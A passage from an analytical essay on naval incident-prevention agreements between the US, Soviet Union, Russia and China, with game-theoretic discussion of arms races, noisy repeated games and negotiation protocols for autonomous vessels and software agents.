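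*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both score zero. A government that builds pays a cost c, which only it knows. If it builds alone, it also gains a small advantage μ. If it stays unarmed while the other builds, it loses d. Almost every government would prefer that neither builds, except those with a cost below μ, which will build whatever the other does.

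To illustrate how the fear spreads, suppose d is 100, μ is 4, and c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 80. Then 5% of governments will build weapons whatever they expect their rival to do. A 5% risk of facing an armed rival makes building worthwhile for any government whose cost is below 8.8, which is 11% of them. At an 11% risk, 18% will build. The share then climbs to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, and at the next step every government builds. They are all worse off than if none had built, and 95% of them would not have built without the fear of an armed rival.

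An arms race is certain, however small μ is, if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is below c. When governments with low costs are rare enough, this condition fails and the spread can stop partway. Baliga and Sjöström also note that the spread cannot start if both sides know one player's true preferences. The owner of an autonomous vessel could disclose such preferences by publishing the costs and thresholds in its software, but rivals would still need some way to confirm that the vessel was running the published version.

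Talking can also help, even though every government has a reason to sound peaceful because it wants its rival to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström let each side announce "hawk" or "dove" before choosing whether to arm. They found an equilibrium in which these announcements carry information. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The most aggressive governments say "dove" in the hope of catching the other side unarmed, while ordinary peaceful governments say it sincerely. Those in between say "hawk" because they most want to be sure what their rival will do. If both sides say "hawk", neither arms, and if only one does, both arm. If both say "dove", neither arms unless it was lying.

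Separating the in-between governments from the peaceful ones is enough to stop the fear from spreading. If aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. Peaceful governments still get cheated sometimes. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one and which Hitler signed without intending to honor.

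This result is fragile because the same game has other equilibria in which everyone ignores the messages. Machines from separate designers would have no particular reason to settle on the helpful equilibrium. An encounter protocol could give them a reason by fixing in advance what each message means and how to answer it.

Baliga and Sjöström write that talk cannot solve the problem if a faulty warning system is the cause, because a sincere message does not fix the system. Talk also doesn't help when striking first brings a large advantage, because a player would then attack even a rival it knew to be peaceful. They cite the political scientist Robert Jervis on 1914, when each continental power thought striking first brought such an advantage that waiting to learn the other side's intentions could mean defeat.

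Faster decisions can push an encounter in that direction. In the patrol example, waiting for the signal cut the loss from 3,800 to 780, but only if no attacker struck during the wait, and each one that does adds 100. Waiting remains the better policy until about 84% of attackers could strike before the signal arrived. Few could if the contact is a slow craft several miles away at sea. Perhaps most could if it is a fast missile or an intruder deleting files, and then the vessel or program should act at once and accept the false alarms. The other side can work this out too, and has to worry about being mistaken for an attacker.

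Whether speed is harmful depends on how long an answer takes compared with how long an attack takes. Two machines with a working link can exchange a question and an answer in less time than a signalman needs to look up a signal. Better armour or a backup copy can help by making it safer to wait. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted the same for nuclear weapons, which should "not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

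Somebody else may also want the two sides to fight. In later work on how a third party can manipulate a conflict, Baliga and Sjöström found that an extremist's messages can set off a spiral of fear when each side's aggression makes the other more inclined to fight. In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), the political scientist Robert Axelrod recalls a fairy tale from his childhood in which a boy meets two dozing giants, hits one on the head and slips past while they fight each other.

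### Mistakes in repeated encounters

Rival navies meet repeatedly, so each side can respond to how the other behaved in earlier encounters. Researchers usually study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player usually scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. A player always scores more by defecting in a single round, but in a long game defecting invites punishment.

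Around 1980 Axelrod invited people to submit programs for this game and played them against one another. Tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, won both the first tournament of 14 entries and the second of 63. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the second tournament's surviving Fortran code running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the replays. But they also found that the original field had been especially favourable to it, and that several lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents and when moves sometimes went wrong.

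Tit for tat handles errors badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the other retaliates, while the first cooperates because it has just seen cooperation. They then switch roles every round, which can continue forever, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation or leave both defecting every time. The mathematician Per Molander showed that, over a long enough game, any amount of error lowers the players' average score to 2.25, the same as if both chose at random.

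States can produce a similar echo. Axelrod's example is the South Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down in 1983, after which the United States and the Soviet Union responded angrily to each other in a short, sharp escalation.

One simple repair is generosity, where a player lets some defections go unpunished, say one in ten, so that an echo eventually dies out. Another is contrition, where a player keeps track of its own mistakes and does not hit back when the other side retaliates for one. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, added errors to the 63-entry tournament and tried both. Generosity worked very well against players that had made no allowance for errors. When the others had adapted to errors, contrition did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without leaving itself open to exploitation. A third strategy called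 Pavlov, which changes its move after a bad score, did not do well against this mix of players.

Axelrod drew a lesson about generosity from a game he ran at a US-Soviet conference in 1988: "noise calls for forgiveness, but too much forgiveness invites exploitation". The Soviet strategist Sergei Blagovolin and the American security specialist Catherine Kelleher played in front of an audience, and each move had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong. Players knew about their own errors but not each other's. Kelleher defected six times in nine moves and won by 25 points to 15. Blagovolin put most of this down to accidents, because he expected Americans, and women especially, to be cooperative. Kelleher had expected him to think so and had defected on purpose. By Axelrod's reckoning, contrite tit for tat would have given Kelleher 27 points and Blagovolin 22, so both would have done better.

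Software should be good at contrition, since it can keep an exact log of what it did and what it meant to do. But contrition only works on mistakes the player knows it made. If an agent misreads a harmless approach and answers it with force, it has carried out its intended move perfectly, and its log will show no error. Savitsky was in this situation on the conning tower, and misreadings probably matter more in ambiguous contacts than errors in carrying out a move. The agent needs somebody to tell it afterward that it was wrong. INCSEA's follow-up procedure can do this, but far too slowly for two programs that meet a thousand times an hour.

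### Rules of Encounter

All this assumes that somebody has already decided which moves the players have. *Rules of Encounter* (1994), by the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, addresses that earlier decision for machines that belong to different owners and have different goals. In the book's imagined scenario, engineers from rival companies meet to agree on a protocol, meaning the rules for making offers and reaching deals. Each engineer is then free to program any strategy they like. Because nobody can inspect or forbid the strategies, the rules have to make good behaviour worth choosing.

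*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) lists five properties that the engineers might want in a protocol. It should be efficient, so that no other deal would help one machine without hurting another. It should be stable, so that no designer gains by building a machine that departs from the agreed strategy. It should be simple, needing little computation and few messages. It should be distributed, with no central decision maker whose failure stops everything. It should also be symmetric, treating machines alike regardless of who made them. These properties can conflict, so the engineers may have to trade some of one for more of another.

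INCSEA does fairly well on this list. It is short, it binds both navies equally, and no traffic controller directs the ships. Stability is the doubtful criterion. Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider it essential where unfamiliar machines keep arriving, because a newcomer will break any rule it gains from breaking.

Their best-known results show when an agent benefits from lying. In one example, two postmen leave the same office on a circular road eight units long. The first has one letter for a nearby house in one direction and another for a house much farther round in the other. The second has a letter for the far side of the circle. Working alone, each would walk eight units. If both are honest, they toss a coin and the loser delivers all the letters by walking the full circle, so each expects to walk four units.

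Now the first postman hides the letter for the nearby house. The remaining letter would take only six units to deliver, so this postman can reasonably refuse any deal that means walking all eight. Both will accept only a division in which the second postman carries every declared letter. The first then secretly walks to the nearby house and back, which takes two units instead of four.

The remedy is to restrict which deals the rules allow. Suppose the postmen may only hold a weighted lottery in which the loser carries all the declared letters. If the first postman hides a letter, the bargaining formula gives him a 3/8 chance of losing. He still has to deliver the hidden letter if he wins, so his expected walk is 3/8 × 8 plus 5/8 × 2, or 4.25 units, compared with 4 if he is honest. Lying therefore leaves him worse off even if nobody detects it.

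The lottery does not prevent every lie. A postman might invent a letter and, if asked to hand it over, write one on the spot. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that under the lottery no lie benefits the liar when the work is "concave", meaning that an extra job never adds more work to a list of jobs than to a shorter list contained in it. Sending faxes is concave, but delivering letters often isn't, because an extra house may lie directly on one route and far off another. In those cases, an invented letter can still benefit the postman. The engineers can therefore find out before they build anything whether their machines will have a reason to deceive one another.

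The closest equivalent at sea to an invented letter is a false excuse. A ship that signals a steering fault gets more room, and its crew can fake the fault for as long as anyone is watching. Whether the rules reward this depends on what a ship gains by claiming a fault, which negotiators could examine for each signal.

The results rest on strong assumptions, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein state in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*. Each negotiation is independent of the others, so no machine has a reputation. Machines keep the commitments they make in public, and somebody can enforce them if necessary. All the machines have the same abilities, and none can pay another to accept a worse deal. Encounters between navies violate most of these assumptions. They recur for decades, no court can enforce the navies' commitments, and a carrier and a patrol boat have very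 different abilities.

The same paper has an example closer to ambiguous contact. Two drivers approaching a junction can tell each other's destinations from their lanes, but neither knows how much the other values getting through quickly. A driver who exaggerates their hurry may get to go first. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a strict and a tolerant mechanism for handling such claims, and find that the strict one is more stable while the tolerant one produces more efficient deals.

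### Deliberate risk and disputed rights

The threshold model treats every contact as either harmless or hostile, but the frigate that edges across a destroyer's bow may be neither. Its captain does not plan to attack or want a collision, but does want the American captain to fear one and give way. A better estimate of q would not help the destroyer much, because the danger is real and the frigate's captain is creating it on purpose.

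In "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argues that a threat to start a war outright may be hard to believe, since the war would ruin the side that made the threat. A shared risk that neither side fully controls is easier to believe, and the side that can stand it longer gets its way. States have used such risks as policy, and they may prefer encounters to stay dangerous because a rule that made encounters safer would take away a tool.

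A predictable machine is an easy target for such tactics. If a rival learns that the patrol vessel acts when its estimate reaches 0.167, the rival can approach every day at an angle and speed that keep the estimate at 0.16. Publishing the threshold could calm a frightened opponent but would show a bold one how far it can go. Designers could add some randomness to the threshold, but that would also make the vessel harder for honest craft to predict.

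*Rules of Encounter* and related papers don't cover this case either. In the setting with the two cars, a machine's goal is a fixed set of outcomes that it tries to reach. Zlotkin and Rosenschein expressly rule out goals such as making the other machine fail at whatever it is trying to do, which is roughly the goal of a ship sent to obstruct another.

Fear is also only one of the reasons people fight. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) starts from the three motives that Thomas Hobbes took from Thucydides: gain, safety and reputation. Better signals help when the motive is safety, but they do little about a government that wants the territory or thinks backing down today will invite a challenge next year.

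Disputed rights are perhaps the hardest case for a programmer. When Soviet ships bumped American ones in 1988 over the right of passage, neither side had misread the other. In the formula, leaving a contact alone does harm only if the contact attacks. But in disputed waters, leaving it alone may also look like accepting its claim, and acting against it may look like enforcing one's own. An agent can't estimate the harm of either choice until its government has told it whose waters they are, and the other government will have told its own agent something different.

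## How well the agreements were kept

American officials and historians agree that dangerous encounters with the Soviet navy became rarer after 1972, but they seldom give numbers. The most specific claim is that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of INCSEA taking effect. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, takes these figures from a 2009 article by retired rear admiral Eric McVadon. The figures come without a definition of an incident or an explanation of who counted them.

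### Counting incidents from 1972 to 1991

A fall of that size is too large to put down to chance. If incidents happened independently, at an average of 100 a year, the yearly total would seldom drop below 80. But real incidents come in clusters. In April 1980 the US Navy alleged eight Soviet violations in sixteen days during a single exercise season in the Barents Sea, which would be a fifth of the total in a year with forty incidents.

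Bogart reports that David Winkler's later book lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The book ends in 2016, so that is about seven a year. At forty a year, the Soviet incidents alone would have passed 300 before the end of 1980. Either the number kept falling steeply after the first two years, or McVadon's total includes many minor encounters that Winkler's list leaves out. Probably both are true, but the two figures can't be combined into one trend.

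How well the agreements appear to have been kept depends heavily on what counts as an incident. The two navies discussed whatever either of them thought had broken the rules. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) instead adapts a definition from civilian shipping, in which an incident is an event that endangered a ship, its crew or the environment, or would have done so if nobody had corrected it. The definition excludes deliberate attempts to cause harm. Training a gun on a passing destroyer for half a minute clearly violates INCSEA, but it endangers nobody unless someone reacts, so a safety officer might not record it.

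Officials in the 1980s described the trend without giving totals. John Lehman, Navy secretary under President Reagan, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s", according to the Federation of American Scientists. John Warner later credited the agreement with "greatly lessening the number of 'incidents'", in a foreword that the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) quotes. Both men had run one of the navies bound by the agreement, and Warner had also negotiated it, so neither was an independent observer.

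McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's book for the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*, accepts its finding that the number and severity of incidents fell dramatically. He also points out that Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important American participant but used virtually no Russian sources. The published record therefore consists mostly of American complaints. Soviet officers presumably had complaints of their own, and nobody knows how closely the two sets would match.

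### The annual review

The two navies can raise complaints between yearly meetings. In 1980 the US Navy sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet antisubmarine exercises, and the first six of the April complaints were about how Soviet ships and aircraft behaved around it. American officials in Washington took these complaints to the Soviet attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

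The two navies take turns hosting the meetings. Senior naval officers lead the delegations, and a diplomat may join them. They review the past year's encounters between ships and interceptions of each other's aircraft, and each side answers the other's complaints. The officers look for ways to make the next year's encounters safer. Anthony and colleagues note that they do not try to resolve political disagreements.

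Sometimes one side stops a practice after the other complains about it at a meeting. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans would raise it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had complained about how American fighters joined up with bombers flying against US exercises, and the Navy changed its procedures. Meetings can also address an individual's conduct. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had violated the agreement and promise to punish him. Schoette called this "an unheard of event in the history of arms control dialogues", according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

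An admiral could hardly have said that in front of journalists. Before 1972 *Pravda*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had all carried accusing headlines about naval encounters, and a public admission would have led to another. Saying it in private did the Soviet navy much less harm and let the Americans know that the pilot had not been following orders.

There were practical reasons to leave the meetings to naval officers. Some of them had commanded ships in such encounters or might have to do so again, and they could tell a careless turn from a threatening one. The Soviet navy also had a motive for making the talks work. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, told Winkler that Soviet officers valued the agreement because it let them deal directly with the US Navy, which set their service apart from the rest of the armed forces.

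Personal relations helped too. When the Soviet delegation's luggage went missing on the way to the first review, Vice Admiral Weinel told his counterpart, Admiral Alekseyev, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev told people for the rest of the visit how honest Weinel was.

The Pentagon nearly postponed the 1980 review. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and Pentagon officials were already considering delaying the May meeting or moving it to Vienna. After the *Harlan County* complaints, the head of the Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, also considered a delay, and a vice admiral recommended that the Pentagon approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward requested one. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement. Cifrino added that the review was the place to seek redress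 for violations, so the Navy should use it. The delegation was in Moscow two weeks later.

The Americans showed their displeasure by declining the lavish outings that had been part of earlier visits. Their hosts were annoyed and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The talks stayed cordial, but the plainer format lasted into the Reagan years. In 1979 the visiting Soviets had toured New York and Newport, while in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden centre in Virginia.

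A harder test followed in September 1983, after Soviet forces shot down the South Korean airliner. Soviet ships tried to interfere with the American and Japanese recovery operation, and the United States protested through the INCSEA channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said the Americans told the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out", and they did. At the 1984 review, another American admiral found the Soviets openly discussing their conduct and anxious to restore confidence.

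### Europe after 2014

Reviews with Russia became irregular after the Cold War, with breaks of several years. In December 2014, Congress added an obstacle by restricting military cooperation with Russia over Ukraine in its annual defence authorisation act. Even so, the two sides met in Moscow in June 2016, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, and in Newport in July 2017. They met in Moscow again in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy (2018). When consultations resumed in 2021, the U.S. Navy explained that the two sides had skipped 2020 because of the pandemic.

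That meeting, in May 2021, is the most recent that the two navies are publicly known to have held under INCSEA. Wider military contacts stopped a few months later. CBS News reports that the two governments agreed in early 2026 to restore the dialogue between their senior commanders. That dialogue differs from the naval review, in which officers go through a year of close passes one by one, and there has been no public sign of the review returning.

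The best-known count of encounters between Russia and the West is the European Leadership Network's *Dangerous Brinkmanship*, which lists nearly forty incidents from March to October 2014. It rates three as high-risk and eleven as serious, and describes most of the others as near-routine. Only one of the high-risk incidents was a close pass, between a Russian reconnaissance plane and a Scandinavian airliner. The other two were a Swedish hunt for a suspected submarine and the abduction of an Estonian security officer at the border. INCSEA-type rules could have affected the close pass at most, so the total measures tension better than compliance with the agreements.

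No comparable list exists for the years just before 2014, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Anthony and colleagues find that contacts increased after Russia annexed Crimea, as NATO ships sailed and exercised more and Russian ships watched them. More contacts produce more incidents even if every captain behaves as before.

Russia has complaints too. In *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море*, a report in the newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, Kartashov (2026) relays the Russian embassy's claim that Danish forces dangerously approached Russian warships three times between August 2025 and September 2026. The embassy says that in one case a Danish helicopter came within ten metres of a ship, and that Denmark refused to discuss an incidents agreement. Many of Denmark's NATO allies have such an agreement with Russia. Comparing their encounters with Denmark's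 could be informative, but would require more evidence than an embassy's list of grievances.

### The Pacific after 2014

American and Chinese crews began using CUES together soon after its adoption. According to the US Navy, the *Fort Worth* and the Chinese frigate *Hengshui* practised it during an unplanned meeting in the South China Sea in February 2015. Later routine use is hard to trace, because officers who exchange the code's phrases and part safely have no reason to complain, and neither navy publishes a count of such exchanges. The code could be working hundreds of times a year while the public hears about the few encounters in which it failed.

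The American figures look worst for encounters in the air. In October 2023 the Pentagon announced that Chinese pilots had made more than 180 risky or coercive intercepts of US aircraft since autumn 2021, more than in the whole decade before. That is at least five times the earlier yearly rate, and it came well after the 2015 supplement on air encounters, so written rules had plainly not been enough. China also suspended the regular maritime talks in 2022, partway through the period, but a two-year total can't show whether this made its pilots bolder.

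Chinese tallies tend to measure American military presence, while the Pentagon's measure how Chinese pilots fly. The South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, a Beijing think tank, counted at least 95 American exercises in or near that sea in 2021, 81 of them with partners from outside the region. An exercise can be included even if every ship in it obeyed every rule. Both counts can therefore rise together, and each government can cite its own as proof that the other is causing the danger.

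Each side can also list the same encounter as the other's offence. In February 2022 Australia accused a Chinese warship of pointing a laser at one of its surveillance planes. China denied it and complained that the plane had provocatively dropped a sonobuoy, a floating device that listens for submarines. Neither government disputed that the Chinese ships had a right to be there, and the plane had stayed at least four kilometres away.

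Incident totals also depend on whose ships and aircraft are counted. Pedrozo found that those of China's oceanographic and fisheries agencies carried out the overwhelming majority of its interference with American vessels between 2005 and 2009. A count limited to encounters between the two navies would have missed most of that interference.

The American and Chinese militaries hold a yearly review under the 1998 maritime consultation agreement, and a working group usually meets a few months before it. Talks had resumed by November 2024, when the two sides met in Qingdao. The South China Morning Post reports that a major general and a rear admiral led the delegations. The two sides met again in April 2025. At the next session, in Hawaii that November, they discussed typical encounters at sea and in the air and assessed how each side had carried out the rules, according to Newsgd's *China,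 U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025).

In May 2026 the U.S. and Chinese militaries met in Honolulu for what U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) called "discussions between operators". The U.S. delegation included the Coast Guard, which is sensible given how many encounters involve vessels outside the navies. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that at the latest annual session, held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the two militaries reviewed the year's compliance with the 2014 memorandum and exchanged ideas for 2027. The public statements about these meetings do not include incident totals, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether encounters are getting safer.

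The Shanghai talks coincided with a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and a separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier in the month. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) presents these meetings as part of a broader improvement in relations. That is encouraging for the talks, but it also suggests how much they still depend on politics, whereas the US-Soviet reviews of the early 1980s continued when relations were at their worst.

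### Did INCSEA cause the decline?

Détente may have caused part of the decline in incidents, since two governments trying to get along would probably have told their captains to show restraint anyway. The April 1980 complaints suggest that some harassment returned after détente collapsed. If détente had been the only cause, however, incidents should have returned to their old level. Lehman, who served in an administration with little wish to flatter Moscow, said in 1985 that they had not.

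Growing experience is harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement. McKinney writes that Moscow apparently feared its young, inexperienced naval officers might rashly start a showdown. Those officers would have become better seamen during the 1970s with or without an agreement. If 1970 and 1971, with their serious collisions, were unusually bad years, some improvement was also likely regardless of the agreement, because such years tend to be followed by better ones.

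Technology had already reduced one kind of danger without an agreement. More than a hundred airmen died in the confrontations of the 1950s, many of which began when American planes flew close to Soviet territory to find its radars. From about 1960, satellites took over much of that work, and the most hazardous flights became less common.

Better evidence for INCSEA comes from individual cases in which one side complained and the other changed its behavior. Soviet ships backed off in the autumn of 1983, one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, so détente cannot explain their restraint. American fighters changed their approach to Soviet bombers after a particular meeting, and experience does not explain that timing. These accounts come from American officers and officials who thought well of the agreement and may have remembered its successes best. Still, they describe the review working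 as its designers intended.

During the 1973 Middle East war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them and gives INCSEA part of the credit. With so many ships so close together, it is hard to argue that they avoided incidents only because they seldom met. But both governments also badly wanted to avoid a naval battle, and we cannot know what would have happened without the agreement.

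British encounters with Soviet ships between 1972 and 1985 could serve as a rough control group, because Britain did not sign its own agreement with Moscow until 1986. If they became safer just as fast as American encounters did, INCSEA probably deserves less credit. The comparison would be imperfect, because a Soviet captain told to keep clear of American carriers may have kept clear of British ones too.

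Historians could also compare the kinds of incident that INCSEA regulated, such as mock attacks, with those it left out, such as meetings between submarines. If only the regulated kinds became rarer, the rules probably caused the decline. The 1988 bumping in a dispute over the right of passage fits that pattern, but it is only one case.

Any such comparison needs to account for how often the ships met. McVadon's count fell from 100 incidents to 40. If the two navies spent twice as many days in each other's company after 1972, that is an 80% drop in incidents per day together, but if they spent half as many, it is only a 20% drop. Few published totals include this information, and navies have reasons to keep their ships' movements secret.

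Reporting errors could bias the totals in either direction. INCSEA gave crews a new reason to report bad behaviour, because their delegation could use the reports at the next review. That would inflate the totals after 1972, so the true improvement would be larger than the recorded one. But crews may also stop reporting behaviour that has become normal. The US Navy's 2022 complaint about under-reporting shows that even a fleet with a long-established procedure can fail to record incidents.

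Publicity adds a different distortion. Cameras are now common, and a government can release a video within hours when it makes the other side look bad. Journalists aboard a British destroyer near Crimea in June 2021 turned its encounter with Russian forces into international news, although Britain and Russia had an agreement under which they could have discussed it privately. Even when an encounter is heavily reported, accounts can disagree on basic facts. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that when a Russian fighter intercepted an American patrol plane over the Black Sea in November 2017, some accounts put the distance between them at 50 feet and others at five.

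### Fewer incidents or milder ones

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, doubts that the agreement changed much between the two countries. In an essay for the Wilson Center, Zhang argues from American records that each government wanted to reduce incidents in the way that best suited its other strategic and tactical aims. The result, in Zhang's view, "merely changed the form of confrontation". The evidence supports much of this. American and Soviet ships kept following each other for the rest of the Cold War, and the agreement expressly allowed them to.

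But changing the form of a confrontation is most of what a confidence-building measure can do. A destroyer that shadows a carrier from a safe distance is still confronting it, but deaths are much less likely than if it were cutting across the carrier's bow. Bogart similarly sees the 300 incidents on Winkler's list as compatible with an agreement that lessened tension without eliminating it. A useful measure of the agreements is therefore how many encounters came close to a collision or a shot.

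Grading incidents by severity would make that easier to answer. SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, has proposed a category of "red light" incidents so dangerous that the two governments should discuss them immediately through a dedicated channel. The European Leadership Network's three severity levels serve a similar purpose. If navies used one scale for decades, a year with sixty minor complaints and no near-collisions would count as better than a year with twenty complaints and three near-collisions.

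Severity is not a perfect measure either. American and Soviet warships did not exchange fire in the decade before INCSEA or in the two decades after it, so the absence of this worst outcome cannot show any improvement. Even if such clashes happened about once every twenty years on average, there would be about a 37% chance of none in any given twenty years. Incidents of intermediate severity, such as collisions, mock attacks, and aircraft coming close enough to force another pilot to swerve, are the most informative because they are serious but still common enough to count. Winkler's finding that severity fell is therefore the most important claim made for INCSEA, and it is worth checking against the Soviet navy's own files.

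## How and why the agreements broke down

Clearer signals would have helped the crew of B-59, but they would have made little difference in the worst incidents since then, because the crews usually understood each other well. Anthony and colleagues distinguish technical risks, such as two ships manoeuvring close together at speed, from political ones, where a government uses an incident to challenge a reading of international law. The agreements deal mainly with technical risks.

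The agreements broke down for at least five reasons. Governments broke the rules on purpose to contest a right, or used the danger as leverage. The rules did not cover some craft. Officials did not answer the telephone. On the border between India and China, a set of rules gradually eroded. Whether software that always obeys its rules would do better depends on which of these reasons applies.

### Ramming to contest a right

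In 1979 the US government set up the Freedom of Navigation program, which sends warships through waters where Washington thinks a coastal state claims too much. The program's legal basis is the argument that a state can lose a right by never exercising it. Soviet rules of 1983 let foreign warships cross Soviet territorial waters only along listed routes in the Baltic, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Sea of Japan, with none in the Black Sea.

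Aceves (1993), in *Diplomacy at Sea*, describes how encounters in the Black Sea became rougher. In August 1979 Soviet warplanes made more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers, and in February 1984 Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of a third destroyer. In March 1986 the cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron* came within six miles of the Soviet coast near Crimea. Their crews acknowledged a Soviet frigate's request to leave but stayed for two hours. The head of the Soviet navy later hinted that his forces might have attacked if the ships had stayed longer.

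The same two ships came back on 12 February 1988. At 9:46 a.m. a Soviet frigate's crew radioed the *Caron* that Soviet ships had orders to prevent any violation, and that the "extreme measure is to strike your ship with one of ours". The *Caron*'s crew answered that they were in innocent passage under international law. At 10:02 a small frigate, the *SKR-6*, scraped the *Caron*'s side near the stern. A minute later a larger one, the *Bezzavetny*, closed to within fifty feet of the *Yorktown* and turned into it, losing an anchor and damaging two missile canisters. Its crew then threatened to do it again. Nobody on the *Yorktown* replied. Both American ships carried on and had left Soviet waters by noon.

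The signalling went well. The Soviets used the ordinary calling channel and plain words, and they gave the *Caron* sixteen minutes' warning. The CIA judged that Soviet political leaders had almost certainly approved the challenge, perhaps reasoning that minor collisions would look firm but measured. Soviet officers later said that nobody had thought of using weapons, and that the men on the *Bezzavetny*'s bridge had ignored an order to put on life jackets. They remembered the *Yorktown*'s crew on deck, waving and taking pictures.

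The *Caron*'s crew reported an INCSEA violation, but INCSEA covers the high seas, and the Americans were claiming a right to cross a territorial sea. The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, which grew partly out of this incident, did not settle the dispute either, because it did not change navigation rights.

The two governments ended the confrontations by agreeing on the law. State Department lawyers had discovered that the English and Russian texts of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea differ. In English, a coastal state may make foreign ships use particular sea lanes "where necessary having regard to the safety of navigation". In Russian, it may do so "in the event of necessity and with regard to" safety, which can be read to include other kinds of necessity, such as national security.

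In September 1989 the two foreign ministers signed a joint interpretation under which warships need neither permission nor prior notice for innocent passage. A coastal state that doubts a ship's innocence must tell the ship why and give it time to explain or change what it is doing. Moscow had conceded the principle of passage without permission, and Washington then told its embassies that it had no further reason to challenge Soviet waters. According to Aceves, no American warship made another such incursion in the Black Sea.

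A machine that always obeys its rules would not have prevented this failure, because both crews were already obeying theirs. Programmers working faithfully from the Russian and English texts would have given the two ships incompatible instructions. The force of the collision would then have depended on what somebody had specified in advance. That might be safer than relying on an angry captain, although the captains in 1988 hit two warships without hurting anyone.

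### Danger as leverage

Chinese captains have more often come very close and left it to the Americans to avoid a collision. On 30 September 2018 the destroyer *Decatur* spent ten hours near Gaven and Johnson Reefs in the Spratly Islands, where China has built artificial islands. During earlier operations of this kind, Chinese ships had only shadowed the Americans and told them to leave (ISEAS, 2018). This time a Chinese destroyer tried to cut across the *Decatur*'s bow, and the *Decatur* had to manoeuvre to avoid being hit. The US Pacific Fleet said the ships came within 45 yards of each other (Associated Press, 2018).

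ISEAS calls the Chinese ship the *Lanzhou*, while Fox News' *Photos reveal a confrontation between US and Chinese warship* calls it the *Luoyang*. Fox also relays a British transcript of the radio traffic, in which the Chinese crew warned that the *Decatur* would "suffer consequences" if it did not change course.

China's defence ministry gave a much shorter account that did not mention a close pass. Its spokesman said the American ship had come near Chinese islands without permission, and that a Chinese ship had identified it and warned it off (Sun, 2018, *Ministry of National Defense addresses US Navy vessel entering South China Sea*). On this account, the encounter was ordinary policing and went as it should.

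The next well-documented case took place in the Taiwan Strait on 3 June 2023, when the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon* was passing through with a Canadian warship, the *Montreal*. A Chinese destroyer sped up and crossed the *Chung-Hoon*'s bow at 150 yards. The Canadian captain, whose account appears in Breaking Defense's *‘Mind your own business’* (2023), said the Chinese crew told the Americans by radio to move or there would be a collision, and the Americans asked the Chinese ship to keep clear. The U.S. Navy says the *Chung-Hoon* held its course and slowed to 10 knots, but the Canadian captain says it also turned. At 10 knots, a ship covers 150 yards in about 27 seconds.

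Within two days, Chinese officials had given somewhat inconsistent explanations. Li Shangfu, then the defence minister, said at a security conference in Singapore that China already had codes for sea and air encounters with many countries, but that the "best way" to prevent incidents was for foreign warships to stay away from other countries' territories. On 5 June, foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said that the United States had provoked China first and called the Chinese action "justified, lawful, safe and professional" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2023*, 2023).

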